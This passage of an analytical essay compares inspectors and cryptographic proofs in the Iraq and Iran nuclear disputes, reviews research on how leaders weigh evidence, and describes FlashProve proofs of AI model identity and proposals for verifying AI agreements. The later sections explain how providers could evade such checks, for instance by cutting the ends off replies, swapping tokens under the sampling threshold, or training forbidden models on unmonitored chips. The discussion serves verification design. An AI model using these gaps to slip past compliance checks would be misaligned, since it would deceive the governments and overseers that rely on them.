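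Leaders who had already made up their minds hardly changed their views. On 7 March, after Blix had described missiles being destroyed, Powell (2003), in *Secretary Powell's Remarks at U.N. Security Council Meeting*, asked instead whether Iraq had made a "fundamental, strategic and political decision" to comply, which inspectors could not determine by visiting factories. Nine days later, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong" and that the IAEA had a record of missing what Iraq was doing. He was right about the IAEA's record in the 1980s, when Blix ran the agency.

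Stubbornness was only part of the reason, as some invented figures show. Suppose that inspectors had an even chance of finding banned weapons by March if Iraq had them. When they found none, an undecided minister who began at 50 per cent should have lowered her estimate to 33 per cent, but a leader who began at 95 per cent should have dropped only to 90. If he also thought Iraq hid things so well that the inspectors had only a 10 per cent chance, he should still have been 94 per cent sure. He would have resisted a cryptographic proof in the same way, because he could have accepted every line of it and replied that the weapons were somewhere it did not cover.

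The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, Blix (2003) recalled presenting his plan for the remaining work on 19 March, the day the war began.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had ended its nuclear programme after the Gulf War, though Saddam Hussein hoped to restart weapons work once sanctions ended. Destroying the weapons secretly broke Iraq's obligations and left it without the records that Blix kept asking for. On chemical stocks, Iraq was in the position of an honest prover who cannot produce a proof, and Washington took the missing evidence as a sign of guilt.

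### Iran's uranium and the vote of 12 June

On 31 May 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, sent member states a report on Iran. The agency concluded that Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s and had never properly explained nuclear material at three undeclared sites. But it had no credible indications of a similar programme at present. A companion report put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 per cent typical of weapons, at 408.6 kilograms.

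Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office said the findings showed that Iran was determined to complete a nuclear weapons programme. Iran's government dismissed them as political and said they were based on forged Israeli documents.

On 12 June the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was in breach of its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which the agency inspects Iran's nuclear material. Britain, France, Germany and the United States had drafted the resolution and based it on Grossi's report. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and nobody from the agency has seen the plant.

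The vote gave Israel diplomatic cover, but it can't have prompted the attack, which Netanyahu said he had ordered the previous November. He justified it partly by saying that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs. This fits the agency's figures, since it reckons on about 42 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium per bomb:

408.6 / 42 ≈ 9.7.

He added that Iran had recently taken steps to turn the uranium into weapons. That claim came from Israeli intelligence, and outsiders could not check it, but it gained some credibility from being paired with the claim about the size of the stock. A government could use a cryptographic proof of the stock's size in the same way.

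Grossi told CNN on 17 June that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. Iran's foreign ministry called this a belated admission and accused him of having hidden the truth in a biased report, although the May report had contained much the same statement. President Trump dismissed his intelligence chief's testimony that Iran was not building a bomb. Secretary of State Marco Rubio instead cited the IAEA's findings on enrichment, and asked why anyone would enrich to 60 per cent without wanting a weapon. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Trump declared them obliterated, but within days Grossi said publicly that Iran could be enriching uranium again in a matter of months.

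Iran quoted Grossi on the lack of evidence of a bomb, while Israel and the United States relied on his figures for the uranium. All three used real findings, and few people disputed his measurements. The dispute was over Iran's intentions, which neither inspections nor proofs can measure.

### An inspector without access

Iran's parliament voted on 25 June 2025 to suspend cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Iranian officials had accused its director general, Rafael Grossi, of preparing the ground for the attack, and a hardline newspaper called him an Israeli agent who deserved execution. The charge of spying helped the government justify keeping inspectors out. Iran also had the more practical worry that if inspectors located the surviving uranium, its enemies might learn where to bomb.

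A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear sites. By that November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, the agency had visited the Bushehr power plant but had no access to any other facility. It could not conclude that there had been "no diversion" of declared nuclear material. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this gap in the agency's knowledge is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. The agency's last estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was 440.9 kilograms, as of the day the first bombs fell.

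The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in twenty years. When Grossi addressed the Council the following month, its members first had to vote on whether to discuss the matter. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* gives the result as 11 to 2, with Russia and China opposed and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Grossi has continued to report both what favours Iran and what does not. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that he said in October that he saw no sign of Iran rebuilding its damaged plants, and in November that he could not confirm its programme was peaceful. A few days before the November statement, Iran's deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors could return to the damaged sites only after the war had permanently ended and Iran's other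 conditions had been met.

Iran might use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its uranium was intact and under seal without revealing where it was, but someone would first have to weigh the containers, test their contents and attach the seals. The agency has not been able to do that since June 2025, and Iran's enemies would hardly accept Iran's own measurements.

### What a name adds, and what it exposes

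An inspector can answer questions that nobody had asked when the inspection began. On 7 March 2003 the Council wanted to know whether Iraq was cooperating "immediately, unconditionally and actively", as its resolution required. Blix answered that Iraq had tried to attach conditions but had not persisted, that its recent efforts could count as active, and that after three or four months they could not count as immediate. A proof establishes only the statement it was built to prove, so if the Council had wanted to know something slightly different, it would have had to ask for another proof.

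Putting their name to a claim can also make people careful. Blix later wrote in his memoir that his gut feeling was that Iraq still had banned weapons. He did not report it because he had no evidence he could show anyone. If he had reported it, he would have been publicly wrong. Powell, who relied on what others had told him, called his own speech a lasting blot on his record. His case is a warning against expecting too much from named sources. He was identifiable and answered questions, and the mistake damaged his reputation, but only after the war had started. Knowing who made a claim helped much less than letting other people examine the evidence.

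Inspectors can suffer personally for unwelcome findings. Blix wrote that Cheney warned him in October 2002 that the United States was ready to discredit the inspections. Washington later tried and failed to deny ElBaradei a third term, and he and his agency won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2005. An inspector's ambition can also create pressure. In November 2025, Argentina nominated Grossi to be UN Secretary-General, and the United States, Russia and China can each veto a candidate for that post. A government that dislikes his findings can now point to a motive for altering them, though the nomination doesn't show that he changed any report.

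Careful statements are also easy to quote selectively. Blix had said in January that some chemical rockets found in a bunker might simply have been overlooked, as Iraq claimed, or might be "the tip of a submerged iceberg". Powell repeated only the second possibility. Iraq's representative made the opposite error, telling the Council on 7 March that the inspectors had proved there were no banned weapons, according to the United Nations (2003) summary of the meeting. People can overstate a proof in the same way. An inspector can at least object when someone misquotes her, though the objection may come too late. Grossi gave his interview to CNN four days after the bombing began.

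## What studies of leaders and publics show about technical evidence

Rafael Grossi's findings on Iran reached leaders who had mostly made up their minds, and one episode cannot show how much a different kind of evidence would have moved them. Researchers have used archives and experiments to study more systematically whom leaders, legislators and voters believe. None of the studies described here compared a cryptographic proof with a named inspector's report in a treaty dispute, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether such proofs can persuade leaders.

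### Leaders and their own impressions

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines what leaders and their intelligence services treat as evidence of a rival's intentions. She used interviews with former officials and more than 30,000 archival documents to study three cases: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and the United States facing the Soviet Union under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term.

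The intelligence services judged adversaries by counting their weapons. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff inferred from the pace of rearmament that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. American analysts inferred Soviet plans from Soviet forces, but their reasoning was sometimes circular because they had relied on assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate those forces.

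Yarhi-Milo found that American decision-makers did not rely on the national intelligence estimates to judge Soviet intentions in either Cold War case. They relied on their existing beliefs and on meetings with the other side, where they paid attention to tone of voice, mannerisms and mood. Private talks with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change Reagan's view of the Soviet Union. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, never changed his own view while in office, despite Gorbachev's major concessions. Stansfield Turner, Carter's intelligence chief, recalled that he had to defer to the president on what Leonid Brezhnev might do, because Carter had met Brezhnev and Turner had not. In her 2014 book on this research, Yarhi-Milo contends that leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*.

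She attributes this to the extra weight leaders give to vivid information, which is concrete, personal and emotionally engaging. She expected them to be reluctant to rely on evidence that is "abstract, colorless, objective, or less tangible", even when it is extremely reliable, and a proof file fits that description. On this account, an inspector who briefs a head of government in person has an advantage, because the leader can question the inspector and watch her answer.

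But Yarhi-Milo studied leaders' impressions of their adversaries, which may work differently from impressions of an inspector. The leaders she studied were also judging long-term intentions, which are much harder to measure than compliance with a limit on enrichment. Vivid evidence can also mislead, as it did when Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, put considerable weight on his personal impressions of Hitler.

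### Reassuring news

An accepted proof is good news about a rival, and people seem slow to believe such news. *Quick on the Draw* describes an experiment in which Americans judged another country's troop movements. They took the mobilisation of a small part of its army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. A leader with the same bias would give too little weight to an accepted proof and too much to a rejected one.

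*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) describes two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. They tested how people respond to a costly signal, an action that a state with hostile plans would lose too much by faking. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their beliefs, so the signals pushed opinion further apart. The calculations in the Iraq case may therefore have been optimistic, because they assumed that a confident leader would revise his estimate as far as the evidence required.

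Consulting advisers may not make leaders more responsive to new evidence. Joshua Kertzer and his co-authors ran a large experiment in which some participants judged an adversary's resolve alone and others did so in groups. The groups began with higher estimates and changed them less when new information arrived. If cabinets behave the same way, a proof that arrives after ministers have discussed a crisis will have less effect than one that arrives before.

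These experiments concerned military moves and concessions. People may more readily accept a technical finding, because they can believe that a rival kept within a limit this year without believing that it means well.

### The senator whom other senators follow

Legislators face the same problem as leaders, but they vote in public and explain their votes, so researchers can see more of what persuades them. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) built a mathematical model of how the US Senate decides on arms-control treaties and compared its predictions with four agreements between Washington and Moscow.

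In the model, the senator with the deciding vote doesn't know whether a treaty is safe, but the president and an expert colleague do. A strongly dovish president would sign the treaty even if the rival were likely to cheat, so the senator learns nothing about its safety from his signature. She does learn something from a hawkish expert's support, because such an expert would refuse to support an unsafe treaty.

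Some simple arithmetic shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that the deciding senator puts the chance that the treaty is unsafe at 30 per cent. If her colleague supports every safe treaty of this kind and only one in ten unsafe ones, his support reduces her estimate to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4 per cent.

Support from a colleague who backs every treaty would leave the deciding senator's estimate at 30 per cent. Even when the president has bought an expert's endorsement, the senator can learn something from how much the president gave for it, because the expert would demand more to endorse an unsafe treaty.

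President Carter needed such an endorsement in 1979 for SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Other senators looked to Sam Nunn of Georgia, a conservative Democrat with a reputation for military expertise. Senator Lawton Chiles told a reporter that SALT was so complicated it hurt your head, "so you look around for somebody you can trust." Nunn wanted defence spending to rise by 4 to 5 per cent in real terms, and Carter had proposed 3 per cent. In December Carter announced an increase of about 4 per cent, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan later that month ended the treaty's chances of Senate approval.

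The two later treaties are more surprising, because the one with weaker verification passed more easily. President George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no inspections of its own and relied on those in an older agreement. Senator John Kerry called it as "flimsy" a treaty as the Senate had ever considered, but no senator voted against it. President Obama's New START of 2010 included a new inspection system but passed by only 71 to 26, after he had promised about $85 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal. Michael McFaul, who worked for Obama at the time, said Bush could have relied on "trust us", whereas legislators did not trust Obama to have made the best deal he could.

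Better inspections alone clearly did not win the argument. But four cases from one legislature can't isolate the effect of an endorsement. Relations with Russia had worsened after it invaded Georgia in 2008, and Kreps and her co-authors acknowledge that they cannot easily distinguish a real hawk from an opposition senator who wants the president to fail. The senators were also voting on whole treaties, not on whether a rival had kept one.

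If senators treat proofs as they treat treaties, the most useful supporter of a proof would be a senator with a record of opposing arms control. Her own cryptographers would have tried and failed to break the verifier, and she would be willing to say so publicly. Colleagues who couldn't follow the mathematics would know that she had no wish to help the president.

### What the public knows, and whose word it takes

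*Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) reports an Ipsos survey of 1,000 American adults from autumn 2023. Only 15 per cent said they knew what New START dealt with, and about half had never heard of it. Once the researchers explained the treaty, 94 per cent called it important for American security.

These respondents most often chose cheating as the most compelling argument against a new treaty. The risk that China would cheat was chosen by 39 per cent, and the risk that Russia would by 29 per cent. In each of the five countries in Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024), more than a third of respondents named cheating as the best argument against a new treaty with Russia. The figure for China was similar. Verification thus addresses the objection that the public takes most seriously, but most people know too little about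 the treaties to judge how well it would work.

Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf later argued that arms control is so technical that people rely on simple ideas and on what experts and politicians tell them. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control*, they therefore regard public opinion on the subject as elastic. Strong support for proofs in a poll would thus be a poor guide to how the public would react after a month of opposition speeches.

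*The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect* (Chapman and Reiter, 2004) found that US presidents' approval ratings rose by up to nine percentage points more during international crises when the Security Council supported the American action. Support from other international organisations made no significant difference. The study was not an experiment, so the Council may have supported actions that Americans would have liked anyway.

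*Let's Get a Second Opinion* (Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues, 2011) reduced this problem with an experiment about an imaginary American intervention in East Timor. Endorsement by an international institution increased support among people who valued that institution and people who lacked confidence in the president. This result suggests that a finding from the International Atomic Energy Agency would influence citizens who distrust their own government, as long as they respect the agency. It would have little influence on someone who considers the agency biased. However, the participants were judging whether to use force, and people may want a different kind of second opinion on whether a number is right.

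A proof could also provide a second opinion, but most citizens would hear about it only from a person or organisation that vouched for it. The experiment gives no reason to think that an unfamiliar group of cryptographers would have the same effect as a well-known institution.

### An 80 per cent chance and an 80 per cent witness

A cryptographic proof comes with a stated probability of error, and people are often unwilling to condemn anyone on the basis of a probability. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case, a bus caused an accident on a route where the defendant company had a bus scheduled at the time. *The Case for Sensitivity* recounts that the state's highest court nevertheless ruled for the company, because liability could not rest solely on "mathematical chances".

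Gary Wells tested this reluctance in 1992 by giving mock jurors different kinds of evidence with the same odds. Suppose that two companies run buses on a road. In one version of the story, 80 per cent of the buses belong to the Blue company. In another, the companies have equal numbers of buses, and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time reports that the bus was blue. The chance that he is right is

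(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80 per cent,

which is exactly what the traffic figures give. As Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999) explain in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, jurors in such experiments see the probability as about the same in both versions but are less willing to find against the defendant on the bare statistic.

Wells's explanation suggests that people could find cryptographic proofs persuasive, although this result seems to count against them. He suggested that people want evidence that depends on what happened. Eighty per cent of the buses on the road would be blue whichever bus caused the accident, whereas the witness would probably have said something else if the bus had been grey. A proof resembles the witness's testimony because the verifier would almost certainly have rejected the file if the committed records had broken the limit.

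An adviser could use this difference. "There is a 99 per cent chance that they are complying" sounds like the traffic figure. "If these records had shown a breach, the check would have failed" sounds more like testimony, and it is also more accurate, because it covers only the records and not a possible hidden plant. No one in these experiments judged a cryptographic proof, so it is a guess that the second wording would be more persuasive.

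Niedermeier and his co-authors favoured another explanation, that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine the defendant is innocent. If they are right, proofs are more vulnerable. Before 2026 a leader might have struggled to imagine how anyone could forge a proof, but her opponents can now point to the forged Google proof.

Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, offers a simpler reason why people resist numbers. A statistic's risk of error is explicit, while an eyewitness may be just as likely to be wrong but no one puts a figure on that risk. The same could happen when a minister compares a proof with an inspection. A careful cryptographer might tell her there is a 1 per cent chance of a serious software flaw. An inspector describing a centrifuge hall may never say how often inspectors miss things, so the minister may conclude that only the cryptographer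 had doubts.

Courts and governments have different aims, which limits how far this research applies. A juror may feel it is unfair to punish a company for owning a lot of buses, however likely it is that one of them caused the harm. A leader who lifts sanctions isn't punishing anyone, and governments regularly act on intelligence that would not satisfy a court. Jurors' reluctance to rely on odds alone may be more relevant to a leader who is considering a public accusation.

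### Advice from a machine

In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that participants moved their estimates further towards advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from people. Participants made an estimate, saw the advice and could then revise their answer. The tasks included guessing a person's weight from a photograph and forecasting how songs would do in the charts.

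One of their experiments included professionals who worked on national security for the US government and regularly made forecasts. They relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made their answers less accurate. A head of government's advisers are more like these professionals than like the general public. But an algorithm's forecast is only a good guess, and officials might give more weight to a verified calculation.

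*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people readily gave up on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. If officials react the same way, one publicised flaw in a verifier could do lasting damage to their trust in it. Repairing the software, as Google did, would make its results sound evidence again, but officials might still doubt them.

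Elections offer more direct evidence about how people use cryptographic checks. Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues (2014), in *Usability of Voter Verifiable, End-to-end Voting Systems*, had 37 people try three systems that let voters confirm that the final count includes their ballot. The participants successfully cast only 58 per cent of their ballots. This was a small study of early designs, and it measured how well people could use the systems, not whether they would believe a result that someone else had verified.

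People also neglect checks that require no mathematics. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020) invited 241 people to vote on machines that secretly changed one choice on each printed ballot. Only 40 per cent looked over their printouts, and fewer than 7 per cent reported the error to a poll worker. Most participants skipped the kind of check that Germany's constitutional court wanted voters to have. Voters in both studies were checking their own ballots, whereas a head of government would rely on a specialist who had strong reasons to look carefully.

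### Testing a proof against an inspector

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give officials the same account of a treaty dispute and vary only the evidence that the rival had complied. One group would read that verifier software had accepted a proof, a second that a named inspector had visited and signed a report, and a third that a well-known opponent of the treaty had vouched for the proof. All three groups would see the same overall chance of error, as in Wells's experiment. The researchers would then ask officials how likely compliance was and, separately, whether they would lift sanctions, because Wells's jurors gave similar estimates of probability but reached different verdicts.

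The work of Yarhi-Milo and of Kreps and her co-authors suggests that the inspector or the opponent would be more persuasive than the proof alone. Logg's results for ordinary people suggest that the proof alone might be surprisingly persuasive, at least until somebody publicised a flaw. Neither prediction deserves much confidence, and the size of any difference is unknown.

*Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy* describes an experiment run on both ordinary Americans and State Department employees. The employees were more opposed than the public to military action against other democracies, and their preferences on war and peace were stronger overall. Experiments on the public alone might therefore give a wrong estimate of how strongly officials would react.

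Officials also pay attention to what they think voters want. In *Atomic responsiveness*, researchers told British members of parliament, and American and British government employees, about different levels of public support for using nuclear weapons. They found that public opinion could make these people more or less willing to favour using them. So a leader who accepted a proof might still refuse to act on it if she expected voters to reject it, and an experiment that measured only her own belief would miss this.

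A realistic test would also need an opposition politician to argue against the evidence. Logg's participants saw a number and a label, without any such challenge.

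## Proofs about AI models and proposals for an AI agreement

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, released FlashProve, free software that can prove which AI model wrote a particular reply. People who use a model over the internet normally see only the text, so they can't tell whether the provider used a cheaper model or an intruder changed the words. Similarly, a government that had promised to run only approved models could secretly run others. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic thinks such proofs could "contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", meaning limits on how fast anyone develops AI.

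### How a proof ties a reply to a model

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its choices depend on its weights, billions of numbers that its developer sets during training and usually keeps secret.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, in the form of a 6.5-megabyte file.
2. A customer sends a question and receives a reply.
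3. The provider makes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights, given this question, lead to this reply.
4. The customer gives the commitment, the question, the reply and the proof to verifier software, which accepts or rejects.

Anthropic tested this on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes. An ordinary processor checks it in 17 seconds using 24 threads, or 21 seconds using one. Making the proof on AI chips takes 70 to 95 times as long as processing the same text with vLLM, a standard program for running models. One H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens a second, or a full request about every nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

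A government could reduce the computation needed by asking for proofs of only a few replies. If it picked one reply in a thousand, proving would add roughly 7 to 10 per cent to the chip time the provider spends processing text. The provider would have to commit to all its replies before learning which the government had picked. Otherwise, it could answer honestly only when it expected a check.

The commitment also wears out. It takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, which describes a competing system from the company MoonMath.ai, gives the limit as 688,127 batches. Anthropic's tests used batches of 24, and

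688,127 × 24 ≈ 16.5 million.

The provider must then publish a new commitment, and outsiders who can't see the weights will want evidence that it belongs to the same model. Google faced similar doubts when it changed the published hashes of its secret quantum circuits.

### An exact proof of an inexact calculation

Most providers run their models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step. Solberg explains that the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers and on how many requests it handles at once. The differences are tiny, but one occasionally changes which token scores highest, and everything the model writes after that may change.

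A proof needs a calculation with a single right answer. FlashProve therefore uses a version of the model that works only in whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring token. On two sets of Wikipedia text, this version's top choice differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions. If we take the lower figure and treat the positions as independent, the chance that the two would agree throughout a 100-token reply is

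0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009,

or less than one in a thousand.

Unsurprisingly, all 192 ordinary replies that Anthropic's researchers scored failed to match exactly. Ticong (2026) rightly notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the mismatch does not show that anyone swapped the model. A state that served an approved model in the usual way would be honest but unable to offer an exact proof. It would have to switch to the whole-number version or persuade its rival to accept a looser test.

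FlashProve includes a looser test that accepts some tokens other than the model's top-ranked one. Whether a text passes then depends on how much deviation the two sides have agreed to allow, and passing no longer shows how the provider produced the text.

Song (2026), an independent researcher, proposes a different solution in *FlashProve-Next*, which lets providers keep floating-point arithmetic and checks random samples of the work, allowing for rounding. The chance of a wrong acceptance is extremely small only for large violations. At the default setting, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass.

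If half of the work is bad, 105 random samples will all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would still have at most a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of escaping detection. To give the same protection when only a tenth of the work is bad, the verifier needs 691 samples, because 0.9⁶⁹¹ is also about 2⁻¹⁰⁵, and the proof takes about 6.6 times the resources. An adviser who told a minister only that the chance of error was below one in a trillion would be accurate but very misleading, because 105 samples give that assurance only when about half or more of the work is bad.

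Song argues that realistic cheats go well over the limit, because a provider that wants to save money will use a cheaper model for the whole reply. That is reasonable for a company, but a government may have other reasons to cheat. It might be willing to pay full price to alter a few important sentences, which the design does not try to catch.

The minister should also ask which tokens the proof covers. By default, FlashProve checks a single token in each request. Anthropic's researchers tried checking every token and measured no loss of speed, so a treaty could require a check of every token. But FlashProve does not check where a reply should have stopped, so a provider could cut the end off a reply and prove the rest. For example, it could remove a serious warning from the end of a favourable safety assessment.

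Sable closes this gap by proving the whole reply, including where it ends. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. As built, Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

### Two verifiers and a machine-checked theorem

FlashProve comes with two verifiers. One is written in C++, a common programming language, and is meant for daily use. The other is much slower and is written in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. A small program called a kernel makes the final check of a Lean proof. Several groups have written their own kernels, so a mistake in one is likely to show up when its result differs from another's.

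The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge, and that an honest prover succeeds. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* explains that the team also connected the soundness theorem to the Lean verifier, which accepts only statements that the theorem covers. The C++ verifier has no such guarantee, although the two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

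That agreement is reassuring about normal files, but a forger would look for an abnormal one, as Trail of Bits did with Google's quantum proof. A government could protect itself with fairly little effort by using the C++ verifier for routine checks and the Lean verifier for any file that might lead to an accusation.

The prover has no formal guarantee either. A sound verifier should reject a faulty prover's errors, so this matters less for soundness than for secrecy. A state that ran the prover on its own secret model would rely on unproven code to keep the weights hidden, and Anthropic warns that even the time a proof takes might leak something about them.

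The team also warns that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code may not describe exactly the same system. Somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the paper and the code, with the help of a visual tool the team supplies. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that those definitions describe Llama 4 Maverick. If the team had left out a step of the model's calculation, every line of the proof could still be correct.

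Anthropic credits Claude with the system's improvements, according to ENTER.CO's *FlashProve*. Opponents of a treaty would point out that an AI company's model had helped build the tool for checking AI companies. Machine-checked mathematics answers part of this objection well, since the kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. The rest of the answer depends on people reading the statements, which the team wrote to be readable.

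Even if a minister accepted the theorem, governments would have to pay people to maintain the software for as long as the agreement lasted. Clubic's *Anthropic développe un système pour prouver l’identité des modèles d’IA* quotes Anthropic describing the work as intermediate progress, which it shared so that others could examine and improve it. Ticong adds that the code's public page labels it an unmaintained research artifact.

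### Knowing the model's name

Even if an adviser tells the minister that a reply certainly came from the model behind a particular commitment, she still needs to know which model that is. If she got the commitment only from the provider, the proof shows that the provider used the same weights each time, but not what those weights are. The Princeton warhead check also depended on a trusted reference object. For a secret model, someone she trusts would have to watch the provider make the commitment from the weights that examiners had tested.

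A valid proof of a model's identity does not show that the model is safe. FlashProve also does not show how the developer trained the model, or what the provider's other chips were doing while the model was running. A state could therefore serve an approved model to the public while training a forbidden one on other chips.

Other proofs might fill some of these gaps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a protocol in which a developer commits to a model before an auditor chooses the test. The developer can then prove the model's result without revealing the weights. The minister would know the score for certain, but experts would still disagree about whether it meant the model was safe enough, and no proof could settle that.

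### Proposals for checking an AI agreement

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. They find that most of the verification technology needs years of work, but that physical access can often replace it. For example, engineers could build AI chips that report their location by timing signals to distant servers, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its position. Inspectors could instead start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras.

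A leader can understand a count of chips and can ask the person who counted them how sure they are. But inspectors need the host's permission, which a host can withdraw quickly, as Iran has shown. The method therefore depends on strong political will on both sides, which Scher and Thiergart assume.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. One method is to rerun part of a declared training job in a data centre that both countries trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Another is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could keep enough capacity to send replies to users, but too little to join other groups in a large training run. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any code.

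*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Governments must confirm that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, that the models pass the required tests, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that there are no hidden data centres. FlashProve helps verify the outputs in the first task but does not address the other three tasks.

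Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification to carry out the tasks. The last column of the table shows whom a minister would probably have to question about a finding.

| Layer | What it does | Who could explain a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Record what the chips ran | Chip designers and cryptographers |
| Taps on the data network | Compare traffic between chips with declared work | Engineers who examined the taps |
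| Power meters and other sensors | Check that declared work accounts for all the chip use | Engineers and statisticians |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations | Officials who heard the whistleblower |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies and lies | The interviewers |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence independently | Intelligence chiefs, usually in private |

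The first three layers could give the most precise answers, but Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to find ways around them until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are nearly ready, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people lie. Other countries also can't easily check intelligence, as with the claims Colin Powell presented to the UN in 2003.

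Baker and colleagues also distinguish complying with a technical rule from achieving its purpose. An inspector might establish beyond doubt that a developer used fewer than a certain number of operations to train a model, but whether that limit protects anyone is a separate judgment. A leader will have to defend both the finding and the judgment in public.

One proposal for an AI agreement is to make refusing to cooperate a breach in itself, since a state that refuses might be hiding a violation. Such a rule would have helped in Iraq. A leader could then truthfully say, "They broke the inspection rule", without claiming to know whether the state was hiding anything.

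Several proposals keep cryptographic proofs in reserve. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would have operators commit to records of their work, and random samples would then be rerun on several different trusted computers. It lists zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B", for use if they mature. The UN's briefing paper *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) puts human-led audits first among its methods and software that leaves audit trails second. It says the human-led audits require some access and trust.

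Cost is one reason for this caution. *zero knowledge verification frontier ai training* argues that proofs of training will make economic sense only if they add no more than a few per cent to the cost of training. It makes a stronger case against the alternative, special security chips, on the grounds that a handful of companies control the designs and rival states cannot trust one firm's supply chain. Song similarly objects that relying on a chip's certificate means trusting its manufacturer instead. After its dispute with Nvidia over the H20, China would be unlikely to accept a certificate from an American chip as evidence of American compliance.

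Proposals like these mostly concern how to collect evidence, but somebody must also tell governments what it means. Scher and Thiergart define verification as giving one party more confidence in another, which leaves each government to judge the evidence with its own experts. In August 2026 War on the Rocks published a proposal for a secretariat that the parties would govern jointly. Its findings could carry more authority than those of either government's laboratory. But if each government could veto those findings, the secretariat could be unable to report them when governments most needed them.

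### A proof that passes in Beijing and fails in Washington

The United States and China have no known agreement that limits AI models. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* argues that the two countries need verification before they can slow down together, so that each can check a claim such as "these chips are only running models and not training them" instead of taking the other's word for it.

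Suppose that both countries promise that their largest data centres will serve only models that the two sides have jointly tested. The data centres use whole-number arithmetic, and proofs now work for replies of any normal length. Each night the operator commits to a log of the day's questions and replies. The other country picks 5,000 at random, and the operator must prove that each reply came from an approved model. At FlashProve's present speed, one chip could prove 5,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 13 hours. If one reply in a thousand came from a forbidden model, the chance that all 5,000 picks would miss it is

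0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 per cent.

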